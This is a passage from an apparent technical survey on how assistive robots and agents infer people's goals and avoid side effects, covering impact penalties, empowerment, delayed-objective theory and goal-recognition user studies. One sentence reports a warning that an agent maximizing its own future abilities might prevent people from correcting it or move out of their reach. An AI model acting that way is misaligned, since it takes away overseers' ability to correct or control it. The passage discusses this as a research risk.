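The choice of baseline matters for people too. The losses-only formula compares the final state with the starting state, which is reasonable if nobody else moves until the agent has finished. But the person in the corridor starts 5 steps from each bench and is only 2 steps from each at the junction. If the robot then blocks the passage to B, the distance to B becomes 8. The formula counts a loss of only 3 because it ignores the 3 steps of progress the person had already made. Comparing the final state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing gives the correct loss of 6.

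*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that comparing against the starting state may also penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. The paper's method instead compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized only once for a harmful action and never for standing still.

However, Krakovna and colleagues show that this step-by-step comparison can remove the incentive to repair harm. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, its actions are compared with doing nothing, which would let the vase break, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, the robot could put its crate in the passage to B and then have no reason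 to move it if the person turned right, even with enough time.

### Penalizing any change in ability

Attainable utility preservation uses the step-by-step comparison. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, often random ones, and a penalty for each action:

penalty = λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total of auxiliary reward i the agent could earn after taking action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. If a builder replaced the auxiliary rewards with the person's goals, the robot would be penalized for clearing a passage, so a version that counts only losses seems a better fit.

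Both this penalty and the future-task reward measure the agent's own abilities, which can differ greatly from what other people need. For example, the agent that carries a shared tool for its whole shift keeps its own options open but prevents everyone else from using the tool. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues developed their formula partly for this reason. They show that the basic future-task reward, without discounting, is a special case of their formula in which all the value functions belong to the agent.

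In related work, assistants try to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much control their actions give them over what happens next. An assistant can do this without guessing what anyone wants. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), two people are locked in separate rooms and one of them has a key. The person with the key has more empowerment, even if they never use it. According to the paper, earlier work mostly considered one assistant and one user. The paper studies an assistant that helps one person while bystanders pursue other goals.

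*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the interests of many people and bases its measure on goals they could have, arguing that their actual goals change and that nobody can identify them with certainty. That is a good reason to protect more than the listed goals, particularly in a place that many strangers use. But this approach discards useful information when the goals are fairly clear. A robot that gave equal weight to every spot in the workshop would spend as much effort on an empty corner as on the bench where someone works every day. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent could break a vase and replace it with something else without changing the amount of empowerment.

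### When the goal will become clear later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for keeping options open. In its model, an assistant shares an environment with a person who knows the true objective. The assistant knows only how probable each objective is until, at some point, the person reveals the true one. It then does whatever is best for that objective. The paper examines how the assistant should act before the reveal.

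Suppose the person reveals the objective with probability p on each step. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant does best if, until then, it maximizes the following reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

E[R(s)] is the reward for being in state s, averaged over the possible objectives. V*(s) is the most reward the assistant could get from state s onward if it knew the objective, and E[V*(s)] is its average over the possible objectives. The assistant also has to replace its usual discount factor γ with (1 − p)γ, because each further step counts only if the objective is still unknown.

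The two weights come from the two possible outcomes of a step, given that the person hasn't revealed the objective before it. With probability 1 − p, the assistant still doesn't know the objective, so it collects the average reward for its current state and continues. With probability p, it learns the objective, and the reward it can collect from then on depends on its state at that point. The table gives the weights for two values of p.

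| | p = 1/4 | p = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the objective is known | 4 steps | 20 steps |
| Weight on expected reward now | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Weight on value after learning the objective | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Discount factor, if γ = 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The second weight can matter despite being small, because V* adds up rewards over many steps. With γ = 0.99, an objective that gives 1 point per step forever has a value of 100 points, so even at p = 1/20 it can contribute 5 points to R′.

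In one of the paper's examples, a driver who has no customer yet waits close to several likely customers. Suppose the driver can wait at the edge of town and earn 1 point per step from small deliveries, with an average of 7 points from the next ride onward. In the center, the driver earns nothing while waiting, but the average is 12 points. At p = 1/4, R′ is 0.75 + 0.25 × 7 = 2.5 at the edge and 0.25 × 12 = 3 in the center, so the driver should wait in the center. At p = 1/20, R′ is 1.3 at the edge and 0.6 in the center, so the driver should wait at the edge and make deliveries.

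In general, it is worth giving up 1 point per step for a better position if that position raises the average later value by more than (1 − p)/p points. This threshold is 3 points at p = 1/4 and 19 points at p = 1/20. An assistant that expects a long wait should therefore give up less per step to stay flexible.

### Testing the delayed objective

Turner and colleagues tested this way of scoring behavior in two small grids. In Options, an agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate gets stuck. In Damage, the agent might bump into a person walking back and forth. One agent cared only about reaching the goal, and the other also had the attainable utility penalty. After 10 steps, the researchers calculated how well each agent could do if it then learned a new objective.

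The agent with the penalty scored higher on 78 percent of 1,000 random objectives in Options, but on only 49 percent in Damage, where the median difference was almost zero. The researchers weren't sure why the results differed. The agent with the penalty did far better in both grids when the new objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, and only slightly worse when the objective was the exact opposite.

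These tests show that the score usually favors behavior that most people would call careful. They are weaker evidence for the formula itself, because neither agent maximized R′, and the new objective always arrived at step 10 rather than having a fixed probability of arriving at each step.

The theorem also differs from the crate example because V* is what the assistant itself can achieve after it learns the objective. A robot that has put its crate in the passage to B may still be able to do any of its own later tasks well, while the person has to walk around the crate. A builder could define the robot's objective as getting the person to their bench quickly, but the theorem assumes that the person's actions don't change the environment, and walking down a corridor does change it.

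The theorem also assumes that the assistant learns nothing about the objective until the person reveals all of it. The first three steps in the corridor fit this assumption well because they don't favor either bench. If people always take the shortest path, the fourth step reveals the whole objective, and the paper has a more general result that allows the objective to be revealed at a fixed time like this. If people sometimes wander, each later step gives only partial evidence, and the theorem no longer applies.

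Finally, the assistant can't influence when the person reveals the objective, which leaves out probing. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximizes its own ability to pursue later goals might prevent people from correcting it, or move so far away that people can't easily reach it. This is a strong reason for a considerate agent to measure other people's options instead of its own.

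### An agent too careful to do its job

If an agent tries to protect every possible goal, it may be unable to do anything useful. If the list of goals is long enough, almost any place the agent puts a crate will interfere with one of them. This problem has appeared in experiments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used the attainable utility penalty to train agents in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. As they raised the penalty, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

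The same experiments show that an agent can provide some protection while giving up little reward. With the default penalty, the agent earned 98 percent as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. In the puzzle where new cells appeared at random, it earned 11 percent more reward and caused 39 percent as many side effects. In another puzzle, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. With a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent in the puzzle with random changes wandered about and usually earned no reward.

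The considerate reward can also stop an agent from finishing because the term for other people arrives only on the last step. An agent that expects this term to be large and negative may prefer never to take that step. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 point per step, continuing forever loses a discounted total of 100 points. If α₂ · F is below −100 for every possible ending, the robot does better by holding its crate forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under expected return if there is no discounting, every step has a penalty and the agent can finish. A builder who needs discounting can count only losses relative to doing nothing, so that a harmless ending has no penalty.

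Krakovna and colleagues limit excessive caution by giving future tasks the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task. This guarantees that the current task gets done, but it makes the protection of future tasks depend on how difficult the current one is. If the agent can finish only by blocking someone's path, the weight falls until the agent will do so. It would be safer to let some tasks fail, particularly when the harm is serious.

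The robot could also stop protecting goals that have become very unlikely. A fixed probability cutoff is simple, but it treats a short detour and a serious injury alike. It works better to multiply each goal's probability by the harm the robot could do to it. With α₂ = 1, spending 2 steps to prevent a 6-step detour is worthwhile only if the goal's probability is above 1 in 3. If the harm is as bad as 600 steps, the same 2 steps are worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 300. The robot can then ignore many small inconveniences and still protect an unlikely goal when a mistake would be disastrous.

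An agent could also protect only against losses that nobody can reverse. The robot could then put a crate almost anywhere, but a robot in a chemistry laboratory would still avoid mixing substances it can't separate again. But the rule has to refer to particular goals. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent with a reward for being able to return to its starting state. It avoided breaking a vase, but in puzzles that required some irreversible action, it caused as many side effects as an agent without the reward, because once it had to lose the reward, it had no reason to avoid further damage.

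Even with that correction, the rule doesn't account for delays. The robot can pick up its crate again and bench B is always reachable, so by this standard the robot has done nothing irreversible. But the person has walked 6 extra steps, and moving the crate afterwards doesn't give back that time. A builder could combine the two approaches by strictly protecting goals that the agent might make impossible, and weighing delays by their probability and length.

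## Waiting, and helping only where the likely goals agree

The robot can also hold the crate until the person turns. With β = 1, about one person in eight takes their first step from the junction toward the wrong bench, so a robot that waits for only one step will still sometimes block the passage the person needs.

| Robot's choice at the junction | Robot's extra steps | Person's extra steps, on average | Total |
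|---|---|---|---|
| Use the passage to B now | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Use the far spot now | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait one step, then use the passage the person didn't take | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Waiting is the best choice only for caring coefficients between about 0.9 and 1.4, and even then by very little. The robot should commit below that range and use the far spot above it. If people never stepped the wrong way, waiting would take 1 step in total and would be best at any coefficient above about 0.6. But a robot that starts waiting when the person sets off has to wait four steps, and both alternatives are better than that.

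### How many steps, and how much confidence

A builder can control how long the robot waits by setting the number of actions it must see before it acts and the probability that the leading goal must reach. A fixed number of actions is easy to explain and test. In the corridor, however, the robot learns nothing by waiting three steps, while waiting four usually makes the goal clear, so the number has to suit the layout. WCD gives an upper limit for this number.

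With a confidence requirement, how long the robot waits depends on both the evidence and the prior. If the robot requires 70 percent confidence, it can act before the person has moved. If it requires 75 percent, it acts after the fourth step, whichever way the person turns. If it requires 90 percent, it acts after one step toward A, but after one step toward B it has to keep waiting because its confidence in B is only 76 percent. It therefore responds more slowly to people with the less common goal.

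How confident the robot needs to be before acting should depend on the stakes. If acting on the right goal gains b compared with the safe alternative, and acting on the wrong one loses h, the robot should act when the goal's probability is above h / (b + h). For the crate, b is 2 and h is 4, so the probability must be above two thirds. This agrees with the earlier result that the far spot is worthwhile only if the chance of a detour is above one third. The formula leaves out what the robot could learn by waiting, which is why the passage to B meets the threshold at the junction even though waiting is slightly better.

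### A helper that looks for common steps

An agent can sometimes start helping before it knows the goal. The block-word assistant that Freedman and colleagues demonstrated does so by looking for work that several likely words have in common. It takes turns with the user and works as follows:

1. Give each possible word a probability, using Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method.
2. For each block placement, such as T on H, add up the probabilities of the words that need it.
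3. Keep the placements whose total reaches a threshold, and treat them as a temporary goal.
4. Plan how both players could reach that goal together, and take the assistant's next action in the plan.
5. If the user's next action matches the plan, continue with it. If it doesn't, return to step 1.

Suppose "mother" has a probability of 0.45 and "father" 0.35, and the other words share no placements with them. Both words end in THER, so the placements in that ending have a total of 0.8. The threshold then determines what the assistant does:

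| Threshold | Placements it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | The assistant has nothing to do |
| 0.6 | The ending THER | It helps with both words |
| 0.4 | All of "mother" | It commits to "mother" |
| 0.3 | All of "mother" and all of "father" | O and A must both go on T, so no plan exists |

A threshold above one half prevents the contradiction in the last row. If two placements each have a total above one half, at least one word requires both, so the placements are compatible. With a high threshold, though, the assistant may find nothing to do even when two words account for most of the probability, as in the first row.

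The assistant also has a head-start setting, the number of turns the user takes before the assistant joins in. With no head start, the probabilities were often nearly uniform over many words. The assistant then found no common placements, chose contradictory ones, or chose possible but wrong ones and made moves that users couldn't understand. One more observation would often have ruled out the wrong words. With a long head start, users had already made so much progress that they found the help less useful.

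These observations come from the informal demonstration mentioned earlier, so they show how the settings can fail, but not how often they fail or which values are best.

Even when the common goal is correct, the assistant's behavior can be confusing. Its plan included moves for the user that the user never saw, and the planner sometimes ordered steps oddly or added unnecessary ones. One user found the expected moves in the debugging output and said that seeing them would have explained the assistant's behavior.

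### When doing nothing gets in the way

The assistant passed its turn when its temporary goal was empty or impossible. Passing is harmless if the assistant is holding nothing, but it caused the failed games mentioned earlier, in which the assistant was holding a block the user needed. Freedman and colleagues suspect that some users in those games were trying to confuse the assistant, but a considerate agent should be able to cope with that too.

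They suggest giving the assistant a default goal of holding no blocks. This is a safe resting state, one where the agent can stay as long as necessary without delaying any goal that still fits the observed behavior. An empty hand isn't quite enough, because the assistant could still obstruct the user by putting its block on top of one the user needs. Likewise, a robot that waits at the junction with its crate may block the way to both benches, so it should wait in an alcove or beside the wall.

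The agent also has to reach the resting state in time. The block-word assistant froze because its planner had failed, so it could not have used that planner to find a way out then. It would be safer to find a place for the block before picking it up, and to leave the block alone if there is none. A robot in the workshop could make the same check before entering the corridor.

When the likely goals conflict, the assistant might also do part of the work. Freedman and colleagues ask whether a planner could drop the contradictory placements and satisfy as many of the others as possible. With "mother" and "father", the planner would still choose between O and A, so it would need a further rule against making such choices for the user.

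### Acting on the expected cost of every goal

A threshold treats a placement as needed or not needed. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, instead weigh every action by how much it would help with each goal. They compare their method with what they call predict-then-act, in which a robot first waits until it is confident of one goal and then helps with that goal. Their robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

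Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

P(g) is the current probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the total cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for goal g. The previous section used the same kind of average to judge a final state. Here the robot shares the person's goal and recalculates the average after every observation.

Suppose a second robot is bringing the person a drill and enters the corridor behind them. Every step toward the junction brings the drill closer to both benches, so this robot can start at once, while a predict-then-act robot might wait at the entrance. If it reaches the junction and the probabilities are still 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, it has 2 steps left to either bench. A step toward A makes the total 2 steps if the person wants A and 4 if they want B, or 2.6 on average. Waiting for one step makes the total 3 for either bench, so the robot turns toward A.

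So this rule lets the robot act even when the goals have no steps in common. The robot then favors the more likely goal, unless the consequences of being wrong would be too serious. That is reasonable for a robot carrying a drill, since it can turn around if it guessed wrong.

The formula is an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimization. Javdani and colleagues used it because they could not solve their problem exactly for a moving robot arm. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the situation, here the goal. QMDP is fast enough to choose an action 50 times a second. It assumes that the goal will become known at the next step, so it never chooses an action just to learn the goal.

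That assumption can make a robot wait too long. Suppose the person is just setting off and the robot with the crate uses QMDP, giving equal weight to its own steps and the person's. It estimates that waiting will lose 1 step, because it expects to know the goal after that and choose the right passage. It estimates a loss of 1.8 steps for the passage to B and 2 for the far spot, so it waits. The result is the same after each of the next three steps, so the robot has waited 4 steps by the time the person turns. A builder can prevent this by telling the robot that the corridor steps carry no information, or by having it plan several steps ahead.

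Javdani and colleagues argue that the approximation suits a person with a joystick, whose continual input keeps revealing the goal.

### What people made of it

Javdani and colleagues tested the method in three user studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics steered a robot arm to grasp one of three objects. They finished faster and used the joysticks less with this method than with a predict-then-act method that blends the user's input with the robot's. However, they felt less in control, and one said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." They leaned toward preferring blending, though not significantly.

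The feeding study had a harder task and clearer results. Participants used a joystick to bring a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. Javdani and colleagues analyzed results from 22 people, who also tried unassisted control and a fully autonomous robot.

For 69 percent of the time, the blending method couldn't predict the bite with confidence. It took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, whereas people using the expected-cost method finished the whole movement in 18.5 seconds. They also switched modes less, used the joystick less, and preferred the method to blending. The difference in success rate was only just significant.

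The likely reason is that the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward, came before moving it to the food and was the same for every bite. The expected-cost method could turn the fork at once, but the blending method began to help only after the user had done most of the difficult work. The grasping study needed little rotation, so early help was worth less. A builder should therefore find out which steps people find difficult before deciding how early the robot must act.

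The fully autonomous robot was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. When the camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, the expected-cost method kept pushing the fork back toward the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

The gift-wrapping study comes closest to the crate example, because the robot had its own work to do and had to stay out of the person's way. Four boxes stood between a person and a robot. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped each one, but they couldn't comfortably work on the same box at once. The predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50 percent confident which box the person would choose, picked another box, and then stopped watching the person until it had finished stamping. A third robot stamped the boxes in a fixed order and ignored the person.

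| Robot | Trials with a collision, out of 26 | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12 | 58.6 s |
| Predict-then-act | 8 | 60.6 s |
| Expected cost | 0 | 65.9 s |

A collision here means the robot's hand came within 8 centimeters of the person's. People gave lower ratings after trials with collisions, but beyond that, the choice of method did not significantly affect ratings. People spent less time idle with the expected-cost robot (0.5 seconds) than with the fixed one (1.6 seconds).

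The expected-cost robot moved more slowly than the predict-then-act robot. It also kept watching and could change course, which the other robot could not do, so the study doesn't show that averaging over goals prevented the collisions. A predict-then-act robot that kept watching might also have avoided most of them. For a considerate agent, the result is still good evidence against committing to an action and then no longer watching the other agent.

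### Keeping two likely goals within reach

Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost can also keep a goal reachable when acting on a single guess would rule it out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from both actions and spoken instructions. In the test game, the person wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors, and each key works only once.

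In one case, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but two doors are red. Door 2 offers the quickest way to the blue gem, which is the most likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. The robot minimizes expected cost, so it opens door 3. A comparison version, which picks one goal at random according to its probability and then follows the best plan for it, opened door 2 in 66 percent of runs on average.

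In another case, three gems are still possible goals after the person asks for a yellow key and walks toward a red key. All three gems are on the left, so the assistant fetches the yellow key on the left without needing to know which gem the person wants.

When the assistant picked a single goal, plans were 9 percent longer on average over 30 problems in this game, and 22 percent longer in a simulated household. The people in these tests were simulated. In a separate study, 100 human participants judged how the assistant should help in the gem game, and its choices closely matched theirs.

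In one gem problem, the expected-cost assistant did worse than the version that picked goals at random, which sometimes chose the right one. After the simulated person acted inefficiently, the expected-cost assistant gave too little probability to the true goal, so it confidently did the wrong thing. It also dropped any goal below 2 percent probability to save computing time, which has the drawbacks of a fixed cutoff described earlier.

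Continuing to watch helped when the assistant had only actions to go on. In the gem game, it chose 40 percent of the right doors and keys when it fixed its estimate of the goal before it started helping, and 90 percent when it kept updating the estimate while it helped. In one household problem, though, updating led the assistant and the simulated person to keep reacting to each other without making progress.

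A waiting assistant has to be careful not to treat its own inaction as evidence of the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the person has a plan for both of them. If the assistant treats its own behavior as part of that plan, it may conclude from its inaction that the person wants something that needs no help, and go on waiting. Their system, like Fu and colleagues' robot arm, avoids this by updating its estimate of the goal only from what the person does.

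### What a short-sighted rule can guarantee

No known method finds the best help quickly in every case. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study assistants that see everything except the agent's goal. They prove that choosing the best actions over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Their proof relies on cases they consider unrealistic, in which the agent's actions give almost no evidence of its goal until the end.

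They then consider a gentler setting. For each action the agent might take, the assistant has a matching helper action. If the agent considers that action a good one for its goal, it takes it and gains 1 point. If not, it ignores the help and loses nothing. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule now comes close:

1. Keep a list of the goals that the agent's actions haven't ruled out.
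2. For each helper action, add up the prior probabilities of the goals on the list that it would suit.
3. Take the helper action with the highest total.

The rule is short-sighted because it considers only the next action. Fern and colleagues measure its regret, which is the number of times the agent rejects its help. An assistant that knew the goal would never be rejected. They prove that

expected regret ≤ −Σ P(g) · log₂ P(g)

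The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. The proof relies on each rejection removing at least half of the remaining prior probability. After n rejections, at most 1/2ⁿ is left, and this remainder must include the true goal. A goal with a prior of P(g) therefore allows at most −log₂ P(g) rejections.

Suppose each passage at the junction has a door, and a robot can hold one of them open. The entropy for priors of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.88, so the robot should average less than one mistake per walk. It opens the door to A, the more likely goal, and is wrong 30 percent of the time. With 20 goals, a version of the rule that treats them as equally likely never makes more than four mistakes, whatever the true probabilities are. No rule can do much better in every case, because Fern and colleagues construct a problem in which any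 assistant averages at least ½ log₂ n mistakes, where n is the number of goals.

A wrong prior weakens the guarantee. If the robot assigns A a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.7, the bound rises from 0.88 to 2.0. The proof also assumes that the agent takes only actions that suit its goal. If someone walks toward A by mistake, the robot could rule out B permanently.

Fern and colleagues tested related expected-cost rules with 12 graduate students in a game where every move between rooms goes through a door. Two versions of the assistant saved the players 51 and 55 percent of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. In simulation, looking three steps ahead raised the savings from 54 to 62 percent. But each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03, which would often be too slow for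 a robot near a walking person.

The assistant in this game never had a reason to do nothing, because opening the wrong door left the player no worse off than opening none. In the earlier formula, h was zero, so any chance of being right was enough to justify opening a door.

Bystanders often can't ignore an action because it changes the space or things they need to use. A person can walk past an open door they don't need, but not through a crate. If they aren't watching the robot, they may discover the change only when they reach it. The entropy bound limits how often the assistant makes a mistake, not how much harm each one does, so a robot that makes one mistake per day can still do a lot of damage. Fern and colleagues treat a kitchen task separately because the agent there can't ignore what the assistant does.

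### Taking an early action back

Acting early is less risky if the agent can undo what it has done. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant for simulated homes that can return objects it fetched by mistake. A neural network guesses possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next for each one. If the person does something that isn't in a prediction, the assistant drops that guess. When no guesses are left, or the predictions run out, it generates new ones.

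The assistant then scores each small task that it could do, such as putting a plate on the table. In simplified form, the score is

value = w₁ · P(needed) · time saved − w₂ · assistant's effort − w₃ · added change to the home

P(needed) is the share of the current guesses in which the task is part of the person's plan or goal. If the person needs plates in nine of ten guesses, and the assistant can bring them in 5 steps while the person would take 12, the expected saving is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 steps. Unlike Freedman and colleagues' threshold, this score can rank a less certain task higher if it would save much more time.

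The last part of the score falls when the assistant moves an object away from where it started and rises when the assistant moves it back. If the assistant has fetched a glass and then learns that nobody needs it, returning the glass raises its score. When the assistant knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person, who can take them to either table.

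Returning an object doesn't undo every effect. The person may look for the glass in the cupboard while the assistant is carrying it, and the return trip takes time. In the corridor, the step that reveals the goal also brings the person to the crate, so a robot that has walked away can't move it in time. The robot could put the crate down early only if it stayed close enough to pick it up again within a step.

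The score also uses the starting state as its baseline, which has the weakness described earlier. It could reward the assistant for putting away a cup that the person took out on purpose, if none of the assistant's guesses about the person's goal included the cup. A considerate agent should record what it moves and put back only those things.

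## Acting to make the goal show, or asking

A robot that waits or hedges relies on the evidence the person's walk happens to provide. The robot can also seek more evidence by moving to a place with a better view of the junction, changing the situation so that the person's next action reveals the goal, or asking which bench the person wants.

A better view can't help before the junction, but it can help afterward if the robot's camera covers only one passage. To learn the goal before the fourth step, the robot has to ask the person or influence what they do.

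### Moving to see more

*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) considers an observer that has its own work to do and loses time by looking. It models the observer's problem as a POMDP in which the other agent's position and goal are hidden. In the first test, a person walks along a hallway with 21 doors and waits at one of them until the observer opens it remotely. On each step the observer can work, which earns 10 points, look, which loses 2, or open a door. Opening the right door while the person is there earns 100 points, and any other opening loses 100.

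Looking therefore scores 12 points less than working. Under the best policy, the observer works for the first few steps, since a person two doors from the start could be going to any door further along. It then looks once, opens the door if the person is waiting there, and otherwise works for a few more steps before looking again. In the second test, a person visits four stations in a room and needs help at the last one. The observer has to walk to where it can see the person. The average scores over 1,000 runs were as follows.

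| Observer | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the person at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances looking and working | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only does its own work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only helps the person | 68.1 | 53.3 |

A few well-timed looks earned nearly as many points as constant free observation, which would have added only 9 percent in the hallway and 2 percent in the room. But no points are deducted for the time the person spends at a closed door. In the room, the balanced observer helped at steps 13 to 16, while the observer that always saw the person helped at steps 12 to 14. A considerate agent would subtract the person's waiting time, multiplied by the caring coefficient, from its points, and would probably look more often.

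In another paper called *Active Goal Recognition*, Shvo and McIlraith (2020) let the observer sense and act to rule out candidate goals, using landmarks and an automated planner. In their experiments, this could speed up recognition and was sometimes necessary to recognize the goal at all.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* gives the observer no task except finding out the goal. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the person's position and goal, and on each step it earns a reward equal to the sum of the squared goal probabilities. For the two benches, that sum is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It rises to 1 when the goal is certain, so the observer has a reason to go wherever it expects to learn most.

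Keeping track of possible positions also lets the observer learn from not seeing anyone. If the robot can see only the left passage and the person doesn't appear there when expected, they have probably turned right. The paper's tests used grids with three candidate goals, an observer with a limited field of view, and a person whose hidden preferences made their route look inefficient. The table gives the share of runs in which the observer ended up assigning the true goal a probability above one half.

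| Observer | Small grid, starts close | Small grid, starts far | Large grid, starts close | Large grid, starts far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the person, then follows | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Goes to the person's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead with a tree search | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two observers learned only from sightings, and the other two also learned from the absence of sightings. Planning ahead worked badly on large grids when the observer started far away, apparently because the search looked only about four steps ahead and rarely reached a sighting. With 50 runs per setting, the smaller differences mean little. The tests also assume that the person is unaware of the observer and unaffected by it, which is unlikely when a workshop robot follows someone to see where they are going.

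### Finding the revealing moments

An observer that can influence the other agent doesn't have to wait for a revealing action. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. They measure this by a total disagreement:

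M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), over every pair of goals i and j

Here s is the current situation and H is the history of actions. For each goal i, the robot has a collection of ways a person might pursue it, and π̄ᵢ is the probability of each possible next action, averaged over those ways. D measures how different two such distributions are. If D is total variation distance, a common choice, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. A situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold.

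In the corridor, M is 0 until the junction, because everyone walks forward, and 1 at the junction if nobody makes mistakes. On the open workshop floor, each bench has ten shortest routes, and four of them begin with a sidestep. If all ten are equally likely, M is 0.4 at the start and rises to 1 after three steps forward.

M gives every pair of goals the same weight, so a situation that separates two nearly impossible goals counts as much as one that separates the two benches. A builder could instead weight each pair by its probability.

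To reach these situations, the robot plans a few moves ahead:

1. It imagines its own next action, the person's reply, and so on. In the cooking task the planner looks four actions ahead and considers only the five likeliest actions at each point.
2. It gives each imagined future a cost with two parts, λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × informativeness cost.
3. It chooses the future with the lowest total and takes only the first action in it.
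4. It watches what the person does, updates the goal probabilities, and plans again.

For cooking, the task part favors general actions, those that appear in many of the possible recipes. The informativeness part compares the goal probabilities before and after the imagined actions and is meant to favor futures that would change those probabilities. Ghose and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10 by trial. As printed, the generality score is higher for more general actions even though the planner minimizes the total, so the signs are worth checking before implementing the formula.

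### Cooking with an unknown recipe

In the simulation, a robot and a simulated person take turns preparing one of 30 meals, which are variants of oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew. Only the person knows which one. A meal takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody makes a wrong move. Ghose and colleagues compared four methods by the number of steps they added:

| Method | How it chooses the robot's action | Average extra steps |
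|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | General actions that lead to revealing ones | 0.70 |
| Information-gain maximization | Largest expected change in the goal probabilities, with a reward for matching the likeliest recipe | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points without history | Most revealing situation, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian delegation | Next step of the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

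Information-gain methods have done well in simulated driving, where *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that a car that probed another driver achieved better results, including for that driver, than one that learned passively. Probing did poorly in the kitchen because the most informative actions also tended to be the most specific. In one trial with a real robot, the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie, and the information-gain robot fetched an onion. The workshop equivalent would be bringing someone a saw to see whether they use it.

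Using the method without history, the robot fetched a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe uses together. Using Bayesian delegation, it acted on an early guess and poured the tomato into the pan instead of the blender. Both mistakes also made the goal harder to infer afterwards.

General actions avoid most of this waste, and they also leave the person with fewer ambiguous things to do. In an earlier example, work at either bench needs gloves, but only A needs a drill and only B needs a saw. If the robot fetches the gloves, the person's next trip has to be for the drill or the saw. The robot has helped with a shared step, as in the earlier method, and the person reveals the goal sooner.

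The effect grows with the number of shared steps. Suppose a task has four shared steps and one revealing step, which can be done in any order, and the person picks each step at random from those remaining. Working alone, the person takes three actions on average to reveal the goal, and five at most. If the robot does one shared step after each of the person's actions, the average falls to 2.3 and the maximum to three.

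A robot that considered only generality predicted the recipe well but kept avoiding the specific steps that the meal required, which made the task longer. A robot that considered only informativeness wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly, which is strange because informativeness is the part of the cost function that is supposed to reveal the goal. This suggests that much of the information about the goal came from doing the shared steps first, and that the informativeness part may not have behaved as described.

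The full method made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal on average, yet it added less than one step. So the robot often did useful work while still unsure of the recipe. For a considerate agent, this may matter more than the faster recognition, because it means a robot can be wrong about the goal for some time without getting in the way.

The simulation was easier than a real kitchen. The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, the robot had the full list of recipes, and each side had to act on its turn. The last condition matters for the method because a real person who sees the robot doing the shared steps might stand back and let it finish them. Ghose and colleagues also ran two case studies with a real robot. Their method added one step in one study and three in the other, while the other methods added between seven and ten. One of the researchers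 played the human partner and described each action aloud, so these runs show that the system works on a robot but not how other people would respond to it.

### Rearranging the space while someone is in it

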